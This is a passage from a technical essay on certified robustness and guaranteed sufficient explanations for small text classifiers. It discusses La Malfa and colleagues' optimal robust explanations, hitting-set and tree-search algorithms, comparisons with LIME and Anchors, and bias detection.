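La Malfa and colleagues explain that the first word affects every later step of an LSTM, which amplifies any change to it. A convolutional network processes each window of words separately. But their comparison uses only certified radii, and the approximations in the proof also accumulate from step to step. Ko and colleagues found a similar pattern when they certified an LSTM that reads handwritten digits as a sequence of pen movements. Later points generally had larger radii, which they attributed to the digits, because an early point shifts everything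 drawn after it. Tighter bounds could help separate these explanations. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), a later tool called Cert-RNN gives tighter bounds than POPQORN and runs at least 19 times faster.

The evidence that longer texts are more robust is stronger, because both bounds support it. IMDB and SST share the same task, but IMDB reviews are longer. With GloVe, the certified radius was 0.018 on IMDB and 0.007 on SST, and the search found flips for 5.1% of the words on IMDB and 37.4% on SST. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the classification of a long review depends on many words, while that of a short review may depend on very few. The two datasets also differ in their training data, so length may not explain the whole difference.

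On SST, which embedding looks more robust depends on the bound. GloVe has the larger certified radius, 0.007 against 0.004 for Keras, but the search found label-flipping replacements for almost twice as many words with GloVe. This may be because a word's neighbours in the Keras embedding tend to share its emotional tone, so the search mostly tries replacements that are unlikely to flip the label.

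### Moving synonyms together and antonyms apart

GloVe gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, and opposites often do. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive". Their method, counter-fitting, adjusts the vectors after training. It measures the distance *d* between two words as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so *d* is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. It then minimises the sum of three costs:

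- Each pair of antonyms costs max(0, 1 − *d*), which pushes them apart until they are at right angles.
- Each pair of synonyms costs *d*, which pulls them together.
- Each pair of words that were originally close costs max(0, *d* − *d*₀), where *d*₀ is their original distance. This keeps neighbours from drifting apart.

The procedure used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs and took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

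La Malfa and colleagues trained classifiers with counter-fitted embeddings on AG News and compared their certified radii with those of the original classifiers. These are L∞ distances, averaged over single-word changes:

| Embedding | Original radius | Counter-fitted radius | Accuracy after counter-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, 5 dimensions | 0.072 | 0.145 | 46% |
| Keras, 10 dimensions | 0.026 | 0.088 | 51% |
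| Keras, 50 dimensions | 0.015 | 0.024 | 75% |
| Keras, 100 dimensions | 0.011 | 0.015 | 81% |
| GloVe, 50 dimensions | 0.040 | 0.043 | 88% |
| GloVeTwitter, 50 dimensions | 0.050 | 0.033 | 87% |

The radius doubled with 5 dimensions and more than tripled with 10, but those classifiers were right only about half the time. The radius barely grew for the more accurate GloVe classifier, and it shrank for GloVeTwitter. The radii also vary widely from case to case. For instance, the radii that average 0.145 have a standard deviation of 0.147.

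The radius alone can't show how much counter-fitting helps, because counter-fitting also moves the words. If it brings a word's synonyms closer, even an unchanged radius may cover more of them. Counting the synonyms inside the radius before and after counter-fitting would be more informative.

### Radii as a measure of importance

Like Ko and colleagues, La Malfa and colleagues treated words with small certified radii as important. They compared the results with those from LIME, a method introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME deletes random words from a text, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple linear model whose weights show how much each word contributes.

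LIME has exposed real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that told texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them labelled atheism.

In a positive IMDB review, the word "many" had a small certified radius, but LIME did not mark it as important. The search found that replacing "many" with "worst" changed the label to negative. In a news item about health, a colon (the punctuation mark) had a small radius, and LIME did not mark that either. La Malfa and colleagues attribute such differences to the curved decision boundary, which a linear model can't follow. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that no linear explanation may be faithful if the classifier is highly non-linear near the text.

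However, the example of "many" doesn't show that LIME was wrong. LIME tests the effect of removing words, and the review may well stay positive without "many". "Worst" is also so negative that it might flip the label if it replaced other words. Showing that "many" is special would require replacing other words with "worst" and finding that the label usually stays the same.

Besides the looseness of the proof, certified radii have other weaknesses as a measure of importance. In the LSTMs they depend on a word's position, so ranking words by radius would favour the first words of a text, whatever they are. They also take more computation than LIME and require the network's weights, whereas LIME only needs to run the classifier.

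### What does a distance mean?

All these results depend on distances between word vectors. La Malfa and colleagues consider these distances a reasonable guide to meaning in the Keras embedding, at least for the classifier's task, because it places "good" near "better" and "nice". They admit that this fails for GloVe, especially with many dimensions. GloVe places "good" close to "bad", and a single distance contains too little information to show whether a change matters. The GloVe radii therefore measure how sensitive the network is to movements of a vector, but indicate little about how it handles synonyms.

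One remedy is to compare the radii with the distances between actual words. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) does this for a small classifier with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words. A radius of 0.0001 was well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing, and a radius of 0.001 reached only the closest synonyms. This comparison is only a rough guide because it is based on words in isolation.

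Another remedy is to count words instead of measuring distances. *TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan, 2023) defines the safe radius as the smallest number of words that must be replaced with synonyms to change the label. The synonyms come from counter-fitted embeddings. Sun and Ruan tested BERT, a much larger network than those in the 2020 experiments. After checking all replacements of one or two words, they found that their lower and upper bounds on the radius were equal for more than 850 of about 900 texts. Unlike an embedding distance, a radius of two words is easy to interpret, although it still depends on the choice of synonyms.

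## What is a guaranteed explanation, and how is one found?

The safe radius measures how far a chosen set of words can move before the label changes. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (NLP is natural language processing), La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) instead decide in advance how far each word may move. They then look for a small set of words that, if kept in place, guarantees the label however the other words move within those limits. Such a set explains the decision in the sense that it is enough to produce the label.

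### Robust explanations and their cost

Let F be the set of words in a text t, counted by position. We choose a subset E of these words to hold fixed. For every word w, a perturbation set B(w) contains the vectors that may replace w's own vector x_w. The guarantee must then cover the following inputs:

B_E(t) = {x′ : x′_w = x_w if w is in E, and x′_w is in B(w) otherwise}

If M(x) is the label that the network gives to an input x, then E is a robust explanation when

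M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ in B_E(t)

If we use the L∞ distance and the same limit ε for every word, E is robust exactly when the words outside E have a safe radius of at least ε.

The whole text is always a robust explanation, because nothing can change if every word is fixed. But it explains nothing, so La Malfa and colleagues add a cost function C, which assigns a positive cost to each word. An optimal robust explanation, or ORE, is a robust explanation with the lowest total cost:

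E* ∈ argmin Σ_{w∈E} C(w), over all robust explanations E ⊆ F

If every word has the same cost, an ORE has the fewest possible words. A user who finds explanations full of "the" and "of" unhelpful could give those words a higher cost. Since all costs are positive, removing a word from an ORE lowers the total cost, so the smaller set can't be robust. Every word in an ORE is therefore necessary to that explanation, but may not be necessary to the decision, because a different explanation may work without it.

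### How far the other words may move

La Malfa and colleagues use two kinds of perturbation set. The ε-ball, also used in the safe-radius work, contains every vector within a distance ε of the vector for the word w. The k-nearest-neighbour box is the smallest box, with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, that contains the vectors of the k words closest to w.

In an invented example, a two-dimensional embedding places "fun" at (0.6, 0.4) and its three nearest neighbours at (0.7, 0.5), (0.5, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.6). The neighbours' first coordinates range from 0.5 to 0.7 and their second coordinates from 0.3 to 0.6, and these ranges define the box. The box includes the corner (0.5, 0.6), although none of the three words is there. If the fourth-closest word is at that corner, the guarantee covers it too.

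Points like this can make an explanation longer than necessary, since the network may change its label at a corner that corresponds to no word. But a box is a list of intervals, which verification tools handle efficiently. La Malfa and colleagues used boxes for most of their experiments because verification was faster and they found k easier to interpret and tune than ε.

A guarantee for boxes also applies to texts with replaced words. If k is 15 and five words lie outside the explanation, the label stays the same for all 15⁵ = 759,375 ways of replacing each of the five with one of its 15 neighbours.

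### Why the changes need a limit

OREs build on the abductive explanations that Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) introduced in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to assumptions that would account for it. Here the observation is the model's prediction, and the assumptions are the values of some of its input features. Ignatiev and colleagues write the model as logical constraints and look for a small set of feature values that, together with those constraints, entails the prediction. The prediction therefore holds for all values of the other features.

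In one of their examples, a model takes two whole numbers and outputs 2 if both are zero or less, and 1 otherwise. For the input (3, 2), it outputs 1. The first number alone explains this output, because 3 is positive, so the output is 1 whatever the second number is. The second number alone is an equally good explanation.

This demand is often too strong when features can take any real value. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives the example of a classifier with three numerical inputs that outputs 1 if x₁ lies between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. It outputs 1 for the input (1, 1, 1). The only abductive explanation consists of all three values, since a large enough change to any one of them alters the output. But if the changes to the three values can add up to at most 1, then x₁ = 1 is a sufficient explanation, because x₂ + x₃ cannot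 exceed 3, which is less than 4x₁ = 4.

Word vectors have the same problem in many more dimensions. If a single word's vector may take any value, some value will usually outweigh the rest of the text. La Malfa and colleagues show that even a modest limit can be too loose. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest robust explanation at ε = 0.1 is the entire text. Each of the ten words, even "of", can therefore change the label on its own when its vector moves by no more than 0.1, because otherwise the other nine would be a shorter explanation.

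Enlarging the perturbation sets can't shorten an explanation, because the guarantee then has to cover more inputs. If the sets are so small that no change within them affects the label, the ORE is empty. An ORE is therefore meaningful only together with its ε or k. An abductive explanation must entail "if the network computes as it does, the label is ŷ". For an ORE, the "if" clause also requires every word to stay within its perturbation set.

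### A text of four words

Consider a text of four words to which a classifier gives a score of 1.0. Changing a word within its perturbation set can lower the score by at most 0.2 for word 1, 0.7 for word 2, 0.9 for word 3 and 0.3 for word 4. These drops add up, and the label flips when the total reaches 1.0. A set of words is therefore a robust explanation if the maximum drops of the words outside it add up to less than 1.0.

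Fixing a single word is not enough. Even if we fix word 3, which has the largest effect, the others can lower the score by 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.2. Two of the six pairs are enough: fixing words 2 and 3 leaves a possible drop of 0.5, and fixing words 3 and 4 leaves 0.9. Fixing words 1 and 3 just fails, because words 2 and 4 can lower the score by exactly 1.0. If all words have the same cost, the text has two OREs, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, and the definition favours neither.

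The set {1, 2, 4} is also robust, since word 3 can lower the score by only 0.9. Removing any of its words would break the guarantee, but other robust sets have only two words. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, call such an explanation *minimal* and use *minimum* for one with the smallest possible number of features. The ORE also depends on the cost function. If word 3 cost 5 and the other words cost 1 each, {1, 2, 4} would be the ORE, because it would cost 3 and either two-word set would cost 6.

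A minimal explanation is fairly easy to find. Ignatiev and colleagues start with every feature fixed and free them one at a time, fixing a feature again if the prediction is no longer guaranteed. This takes one check per feature, but the result depends on the order in which they try the features. If we start with word 1 and go through the text, we can free words 1 and 2 and end with {3, 4}. If we start with word 3, we can't free anything else and end with {1, 2, 4}.

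Minimal explanations are sometimes only slightly larger than minimum ones. On US Congress voting records with 16 features, Ignatiev and colleagues found that minimal explanations had an average of 4.56 features and minimum ones 3.46. Finding a minimum explanation can require a number of checks that grows exponentially with the number of features. A text of 50 words has about 10¹⁵ subsets, too many to check one by one.

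In real networks, unlike in the example, the effect of changing one word depends on the others. Boumazouza and colleagues use linear relaxation to give each feature a worst-case contribution towards changing the label. These contributions can be added, so the method can free many features at once if their total contribution is within the margin. The resulting explanation is valid but can contain unnecessary features, because the contributions are overestimates. La Malfa and colleagues adapted two existing algorithms to find optimal explanations.

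### Collecting counterexamples

The first algorithm, which Ignatiev and colleagues had used for abductive explanations, uses counterexamples from failed checks. When a candidate explanation is not robust, there is a counterexample, which is an input that keeps the fixed words, changes some of the others, and gets a different label. Every robust explanation must contain at least one of the changed words, because otherwise the same counterexample would refute it too.

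A hitting set is a set that shares at least one member with every set in a given collection. The algorithm collects the sets of changed words and repeats these steps:

1. It finds the cheapest hitting set of the collection, which is the empty set at the start.
2. It checks whether this candidate is a robust explanation.
3. If so, it returns the candidate. If not, it adds the words changed by a counterexample to the collection as a new set.

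The table shows one possible run on the four-word text, with equal costs.

| Round | Sets to hit | Words held fixed | Largest drop from the free words | Words changed by the counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 2.1 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | {2, 3} | 2 | 1.4 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | {2, 3}, {1, 3} | 3 | 1.2 | 2 and 4 |
| 4 | {2, 3}, {1, 3}, {2, 4} | 1 and 2 | 1.2 | 3 and 4 |
| 5 | {2, 3}, {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {3, 4} | 2 and 3 | 0.5 | no counterexample |

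In the third round, word 3 is a smallest hitting set because it belongs to both sets in the collection. Once the algorithm adds {2, 4}, no single word hits all three sets, so it moves on to pairs. In the last round, {2, 3} and {3, 4} are the only pairs that hit all four sets. The run in the table returns {2, 3}, but {3, 4} would also have passed the check.

The result is optimal because every robust explanation hits every set in the collection. The lowest-cost hitting set therefore never costs more than an ORE, and if it is robust, it is an ORE. The algorithm must also stop eventually, because it never proposes the same candidate twice. A counterexample changes none of the words in the candidate it refutes, so that candidate does not hit the new set.

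Finding the minimum-weight hitting set is NP-hard, although *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern optimisation software can solve the problem in practice. La Malfa and colleagues had more trouble with the number of rounds, and with large perturbation sets the algorithm often failed to finish in a reasonable time.

The search is difficult partly because a counterexample may change more words than necessary. Suppose every counterexample in the four-word text changed all the free words. The first set would be {1, 2, 3, 4}, which any word hits. The algorithm would then have to rule out all four single words before trying a pair, and need between six and ten checks instead of five.

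La Malfa and colleagues therefore added a search for *sparse* attacks, which change the label by moving the vectors of only a few words. The search picks several random groups of words outside the candidate explanation and moves their vectors with the fast gradient sign method, which uses the network's gradient to shift each coordinate by a fixed step in the most damaging direction. If some of these attacks change the label, the search keeps the most effective one and tries again with one word fewer per group. It stops when it can't reduce the number of words further or has used up its budget of attempts.

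These attacks find counterexamples without calling the verifier, and the small sets they yield are harder to hit, so they rule out more candidates. The guarantee still holds because every set in the collection comes from a real change of label, and the algorithm returns an explanation only after the verifier has proved it robust.

### Freeing as many words as possible

The second algorithm looks for the words that can be left out of the explanation. It comes from *Minimum Satisfying Assignments for SMT* by Dillig, Dillig and colleagues. SMT, or satisfiability modulo theories, is the problem of deciding whether a formula about numbers or other objects can be true. A minimum satisfying assignment gives values to the set of variables with the lowest total weight that makes the formula true whatever values the other variables take.

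One of their examples is the formula "x + y + w > 0 or x + y + z + w < 5". Setting z = 0 is enough to make it true. If x + y + w is positive, the first condition holds, and if not, the whole sum is at most 0 and the second condition holds. The assignment x = y = w = −1 and z = 5 also works. It is minimal because we can't drop any of its four values, but it is not the minimum, which sets only one variable.

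The variables left free by a minimum satisfying assignment form a maximum universal subset, the set with the highest total cost that can vary without making the formula false. If every word has the same cost, this is the largest set of words that can all change at once without affecting the label. The remaining words are an ORE.

The algorithm searches a tree of choices in which each word is either freed or kept fixed. It can skip large parts of the tree. If freeing a set of words lets the label change, freeing any larger set that contains them will too, so the algorithm doesn't need to try those sets. It can also abandon a branch when the words still available could not improve on the best result so far. La Malfa and colleagues added a step called *shrink*, which tests each remaining word after every choice and discards those that can no longer be freed.

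On the four-word text, starting with the words that have the largest effect, the search goes as follows:

1. It frees word 3, which can lower the score by 0.9. Any other word would bring the total above 1.0, so *shrink* discards them all. The best result so far is one free word, which corresponds to the explanation {1, 2, 4}.
2. It goes back, keeps word 3 fixed and frees word 2. Adding word 4 would bring the total to 1.0, so *shrink* discards it. Adding word 1 brings the total to only 0.9. The best result is now two free words, and the explanation is {3, 4}.
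3. It keeps both words 2 and 3 fixed. Only words 1 and 4 are left, so this branch can't free more than two words, and the search ends.

This run returns {3, 4}, while the run with hitting sets returned {2, 3}. Two users who apply different algorithms to the same decision can therefore get different explanations that are both correct and optimal. La Malfa and colleagues note that once the cost of an optimum is known, one can list every combination of words with that cost and check each one.

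The algorithms also differ in what they provide if they run out of time. Once one branch has succeeded, the tree search has a robust explanation, though it may not be the shortest. The hitting-set algorithm has only a lower limit on the cost. After the third round in the table, for example, we know that an explanation needs at least two words, but we don't yet have one.

### What the verifiers do

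Both algorithms repeatedly check whether a set of words is a robust explanation, and each check is a robustness problem of the kind described earlier. The tools La Malfa used in 2020 aren't enough here because they return either a proof or nothing, and the hitting-set algorithm needs a counterexample whenever there is no proof.

La Malfa and colleagues therefore used Marabou and Neurify, which can provide both. Marabou's team includes Guy Katz and Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex. Marabou turns the network and the property into a system of constraints and solves it. Its entry in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes the analysis as complete.

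Neurify, which Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) presented in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, begins with linear relaxation and refines it only where necessary. We can follow its approach on the two-dimensional classifier from the section on safe radii, whose word lies at (0.6, 0.4) and whose true L∞ radius is 0.2. For a box with ε = 0.18:

1. Linear relaxation gives a lower limit of 0.5 − 3 × 0.18 = −0.04 for the margin. The limit is negative, so there might be a counterexample. The relaxed problem places it at the corner (0.42, 0.22).
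2. Neurify runs the actual network on this point. The margin there is 0.64 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.04, which is positive, so the counterexample is false.
3. It splits the problem at the ReLU that the relaxation has approximated. For x₁ ≥ x₂, the margin is at least 2 × 0.22 − 0.4 = 0.04, and for x₁ < x₂ it is at least 0.24. Both are positive, which proves that the label is safe.

When a network needs several such splits, Wang and colleagues begin with the nodes that have the greatest influence on the output.

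La Malfa and colleagues found that Marabou was fast on fully connected networks, where every node receives input from all nodes in the previous layer, but needed a lot of memory for convolutional networks. Neurify was more efficient on convolutional networks but accepted inputs only as square grids, which is awkward for text.

A verifier may still run out of time. For the method that frees one feature at a time, Huang and Marques-Silva suggest keeping a feature fixed if the verifier reaches no answer about it. The explanation stays robust but may contain unnecessary features. An ORE has no such easy fallback, because proving that it is optimal requires an answer about every better candidate that the algorithm has not otherwise ruled out.

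### Anchors: high probability instead of proof

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) also look for words that are sufficient for a prediction, but they require this only with high probability. In their example, a classifier labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the explanation is the rule that the text contains "not" and "bad". To test a rule, they keep its words and replace others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words whose embeddings are close to those of the originals.

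Let D be the distribution of these altered texts. Two numbers describe a rule A:

- Its *precision* is the probability that a text drawn from D keeps the original label, given that A holds in it.
- Its *coverage* is the probability that A holds in a text drawn from D.

An anchor is a rule whose precision meets a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. They prefer anchors with high coverage, since these apply to more texts. Their method starts with an empty rule and adds words one at a time, using samples to estimate which addition gives the highest precision. Like LIME, it only has to run the classifier.

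The four-word text shows how an anchor can miss a failure. Suppose the rule is that words 1 and 3 are present, and words 2 and 4 each have 20 equally likely replacements, only one of which causes the largest possible drop. The label flips only if both words get their worst replacement, which happens with probability 1/400. The rule's precision is 99.75%, far above the threshold, but {1, 3} is not a robust explanation. A sample of 100 texts would have only about a 22% chance of including the failure.

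A robust explanation has a precision of exactly 1 if D draws replacements only from the perturbation sets. The proof then covers every text that D can produce with the explanation's words in place, so all of these texts keep the label. If D also draws words from outside the perturbation sets, some texts may get another label, and the precision can fall below 1.

La Malfa and colleagues also prove that adding words to an explanation never increases its coverage, because each additional word is one more condition for a text to meet. They take this as a reason to minimise the number of words. The result applies only when one explanation contains the other, so it doesn't guarantee that an ORE has the highest coverage of all robust explanations. It is also uninformative when D draws vectors from a continuous range, because the probability of drawing a word's exact original vector is then zero,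 and so is the coverage of every explanation that contains at least one word.

### Repairing an explanation

A robust explanation can start from an anchor or a list of words from LIME. La Malfa and colleagues add an *include constraint*, which requires the explanation to contain a given set of words F′, and look for the optimal robust explanation that meets it. A solution always exists, since the whole text contains F′ and is robust.

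In the example, the anchor {1, 3} needs one more word for a proof, and either remaining word is enough. Adding word 2 leaves only word 4 free, with a possible drop of 0.3, and adding word 4 leaves only word 2 free, with a possible drop of 0.7.

The repaired explanation is optimal only among those that keep the original words. In {1, 2, 3}, word 1 is unnecessary because {2, 3} is already robust. Computing an ORE from scratch is therefore better for a user who wants the shortest sufficient reason. A repair is more useful for judging another explanation method, because the number of words added shows how far the original explanation was from being sufficient.

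### Detecting bias

An *exclude constraint* instead forbids certain words. La Malfa and colleagues use it to test whether a decision depends on words that should not matter, such as the name of a film's director in a review. They call these words protected, and they call a decision biased if changing only those words, within their perturbation sets, can change the label.

They prove that a decision is biased exactly when no robust explanation avoids the protected words. The argument has two directions:

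- Suppose that changing only protected words can flip the label. An explanation without protected words leaves all of them free to change, so it can't be robust.
- Suppose that no robust explanation avoids the protected words. Then even fixing *all* the unprotected words is not enough to guarantee the label. The only words left to change are the protected ones, so changing them must be able to flip it.

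If only word 3 is protected in the four-word text, {1, 2, 4} is a robust explanation that avoids it, so the decision is not biased. This agrees with the definition, since word 3 can lower the score by only 0.9. If words 1 and 3 are both protected, the largest explanation that avoids them is {2, 4}. It is not robust, because words 1 and 3 together can lower the score by 1.1, so the decision is biased.

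La Malfa and colleagues apply the constraint without changing the algorithms by making each protected word cost more than all the unprotected words combined. An ORE will then contain a protected word only if there is no alternative. If words 1 and 3 are protected, we could give them a cost of 3 each and words 2 and 4 a cost of 1 each. The lowest-cost robust explanations are {2, 3} and {3, 4}. Both contain word 3, which reveals the bias.

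The second half of the proof also implies that we can detect bias by fixing every unprotected word and running the verifier once. We need to search for an ORE only if we also want to know which words, protected or not, are sufficient for the decision.

The definition of bias comes from Darwiche and Hirth (2020), who studied classifiers with yes-or-no features in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*. One of their classifiers admits students who have passed an entrance exam and meet at least one of four other conditions, including coming from a rich hometown. Susan has passed the exam, has high grades and comes from a rich hometown. Her admission isn't biased, because her exam and grades are sufficient without the hometown. But her exam and hometown are also sufficient without the grades, and an otherwise identical applicant with low grades would be admitted only because of the hometown.

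*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) states the general rule. If some minimal explanations of a decision contain protected features and others don't, the decision is unbiased, but the classifier makes a biased decision on some other input. The same happens in the four-word text with word 3 protected. If we change word 1 so that the score falls to 0.8, the label stays the same, but changing word 3 alone can now lower the score by 0.9 and flip the label. A classifier can therefore be biased even if its decision on one text is not, and one explanation of that decision may be enough to show this.

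For text, the result also depends on what the perturbation set contains. If the box around a director's name includes vectors for words such as "awful", a change of label may show only that the classifier reacts to "awful". A box drawn around other names would be a fairer test, and La Malfa and colleagues note that they can compute a box for any chosen set of words.

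## What do guaranteed explanations reveal, and how far do they scale?

La Malfa and colleagues computed OREs for 40 texts from each of three datasets: SST, IMDB and Twitter (tweets labelled positive or negative). Half the texts from each were positive and half negative. They deliberately included strong opinions and constructions that classifiers often misread, such as double negation, so percentages from these samples can't be used to estimate how often something happens in ordinary reviews or tweets.

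The networks were small, with three to six layers and fewer than 20,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each word had a vector of only five numbers, a compromise between accuracy and what the verifiers could prove, so the longest inputs, at 100 words, had 500 numbers. Test accuracy ranged from 69% for the weakest IMDB network to 89% for the best SST network.

### Anchors with high precision but no guarantee

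An anchor is a set of words that keeps the label the same in nearly all sampled texts. La Malfa and colleagues computed anchors for SST and Twitter texts, then used a verifier to check whether each anchor was also a robust explanation. The perturbation sets were boxes around each word's nearest neighbours, with 15 neighbours for the fully connected networks and 25 for the convolutional ones.

| Network and dataset | Average precision of anchors | Anchors that were robust |
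|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SST | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, SST | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

If the first two rows cover all 40 texts, their percentages correspond to five and three robust anchors. These counts are too small for the differences between rows to mean much. The boxes were also larger for the convolutional networks, so the table doesn't show that those networks have more fragile anchors.

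The two columns can differ so much because precision is an average over sampled texts, while robustness depends on the worst point in the boxes. An anchor with a precision of 0.996 still fails for about four sampled texts in 1,000.

The gap can become extreme when many words are free to change. Suppose an anchor leaves 20 words free and the current label leads by 1.0. Each free word can shift the lead by any amount between −0.1 and +0.1, with all amounts equally likely. In a random sample, most of these shifts cancel out. Their total has a standard deviation of about 0.26, so fewer than one text in 10,000 loses the whole lead, and the anchor's precision is above 0.9999. But the anchor isn't robust, because if all 20 words shift the lead by −0.1, it falls by 2.0 and the label changes.

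La Malfa and colleagues had expected precise anchors to do fairly well, because the boxes are small compared with the range of texts that Anchors samples. A language model proposed the replacement words in those samples, and it could pick words far outside the boxes. However, the boxes also contain points that correspond to no word, so no sample can include them.

A five-dimensional box defined by 15 neighbours has 32 corners and infinitely many points in between, so almost all of its points match no word. If the verifier's counterexample is at one of these empty points, the failure may never occur in a real text. The percentages in the table count both these failures and those caused by real words, so the share of anchors that a real replacement would break could be much smaller. We could find out by searching only the combinations of neighbouring words.

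Sampling can also produce unnatural inputs. Anchors can replace words with a fixed placeholder instead of using a language model, and *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) warns that this can generate meaningless sentences.

The comparison still shows that a precision near 1 cannot replace a proof about the boxes, although La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that Anchors was not designed to provide one. The same gap appears with images, where the objection is weaker because a slightly altered picture is still a picture. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) checked anchors while allowing only tiny changes to the remaining pixels. Only 25% of the anchors for handwritten digits were sufficient, compared with 17% for traffic signs and 3% for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

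An anchor's precision also means little without its length. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) notes that the anchor method sets no formal limit on anchor size, so high precision may come from holding most of the text fixed.

### Names, negations and repairs

Some OREs pointed to faults in the classifiers. The explanation for the ten-word SST input "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida" consisted of seven words: "whether", "or", "are", "enlightened", "by", "any" and "Derrida". La Malfa and colleagues found no robust explanation without "Derrida". Their result on bias implies that moving the vector for "Derrida" by at most 0.05, with every other word fixed, can change the label.

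They found a similar dependence on proper names in a review of an Austin Powers film and in one that mentions Salma Hayek. The first case is more convincing because its boxes enclose only 27 neighbours per word. The second needed boxes around 375 neighbours, which may well include emotionally charged words. If so, the label could change because of those words, and the name might matter little.

Another example is "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected", which a fully connected network labelled negative. La Malfa and colleagues conclude from the explanation that the network treated "not" as evidence of a negative review and did not account for its reversal of "dreadful". This is plausible, but the proof shows only that the words in the explanation are sufficient for the label. "Not" may instead have moved the score towards positive, but by less than "dreadful" moved it towards negative.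 Removing "not" and checking which way the score moves would help distinguish the two.

A convolutional network labelled the same sentence correctly, but the anchor for its prediction was not robust. La Malfa and colleagues made this anchor and those for two other reviews robust by adding as few words as possible.

### Running times

La Malfa and colleagues stopped any run that had not finished after two hours. The table shows times in seconds for five texts chosen to illustrate the effect of sparse attacks. The perturbation sets were ε-balls.

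| Text | ε | Hitting sets | Hitting sets with sparse attacks | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious!" | 0.05 | 87.7 | 8.7 | 47.6 |
| "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" | 0.05 | 115.0 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| "this one is baaaaad movie!" | 0.05 | over 2 hours | 79.2 | 0.8 |
| Tweet about a day of chores | 0.1 | over 2 hours | 1,520.8 | 0.4 |
| Tweet asking for a reply | 0.05 | over 2 hours | 159.1 | 930.8 |

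Sparse attacks made the hitting-set algorithm about ten times faster on the first two texts and brought the other three within the limit, but the tree search was still faster on three of the five, once by a factor of more than 3,000. It's hard to tell in advance which algorithm will be faster, so a user could run both and stop when either finishes.

The algorithms take much longer on larger perturbation sets. In a separate comparison, the slowest tree search took about 16 seconds at ε = 0.01, six minutes at ε = 0.05 and 85 minutes at ε = 0.1. The slowest hitting-set run at ε = 0.1 took 118 minutes, just inside the time limit. These maxima hold if the published figures are midpoints and half-ranges, an interpretation that fits the numbers better than means and standard deviations. On the same interpretation, explanations ranged from 0 to 10 words at ε = 0.01 and from 5 to 10 at ε = 0.1. For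 some larger texts and values of ε, the algorithms found no explanation within the limit.

### Is a short sufficient set a good explanation?

A short explanation is easy to read, but its length depends as much on the perturbation set as on the decision. For images of handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues found that increasing the radius from 0.007 to 0.012 lengthened the average explanation from 59 pixels to 219. For text, there is no obvious reason to choose k = 15 over k = 25, and a user who sees only the highlighted words can't tell which was used.

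Explanations without a proof also depend on how the words outside the explanation are replaced. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains networks to output a label along with a set of words sufficient for that label. On IMDB reviews, the sets tended to be larger when training replaced the other words at random than when it replaced them all with one fixed token.

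The algorithm also affects the size of an explanation. When Bassan and colleagues freed one feature at a time, their explanations averaged 153 pixels if they began with the pixels that affected the output least, and 231 if they went through the image in order. An ORE avoids this problem, but a text may have several, and showing only one could suggest that the words in it are uniquely important.

An odd word in an ORE may not reflect a flaw in the classifier. The OREs of weaker classifiers sometimes included "film" or "and", while those of more accurate classifiers tended to be more sensible. La Malfa and colleagues take the odd words as evidence of the classifier's shortcomings. They may be right, but "film" could also appear because the label changes at a point in its box that matches no real word, or because the algorithm happened to return one of several equally short explanations. We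 could test the first possibility by replacing "film" with each of its real neighbours, and the second by forbidding "film" and looking for another explanation of the same length.

Comparing explanations with human judgements would also help. Bassan and colleagues did this for traffic signs, using annotations that mark where the sign is in each image. About 93% of the pixels in their explanations lay within the marked area, compared with 60% for Anchors. Such agreement is reassuring, but an explanation that disagrees with the annotations isn't necessarily wrong, since the network may rely on the background.

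### Larger networks, but mostly for images

Min Wu, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on text, later worked on verified explanations at Stanford with Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett. Their system, *VeriX* (2022), frees one feature at a time, like the simple method described earlier. Its successor, VeriX+, can test many pixels at once and splits the group only when the proof fails. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports explanations 38% smaller for traffic signs and running time 90% shorter for handwritten digits. It also finds that the size of an explanation helps to detect misclassified images and images unlike the training data.

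Guy Katz's group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, working with researchers in Munich, took a different approach: shrinking the network. The method of Bassan and colleagues checks each feature as follows:

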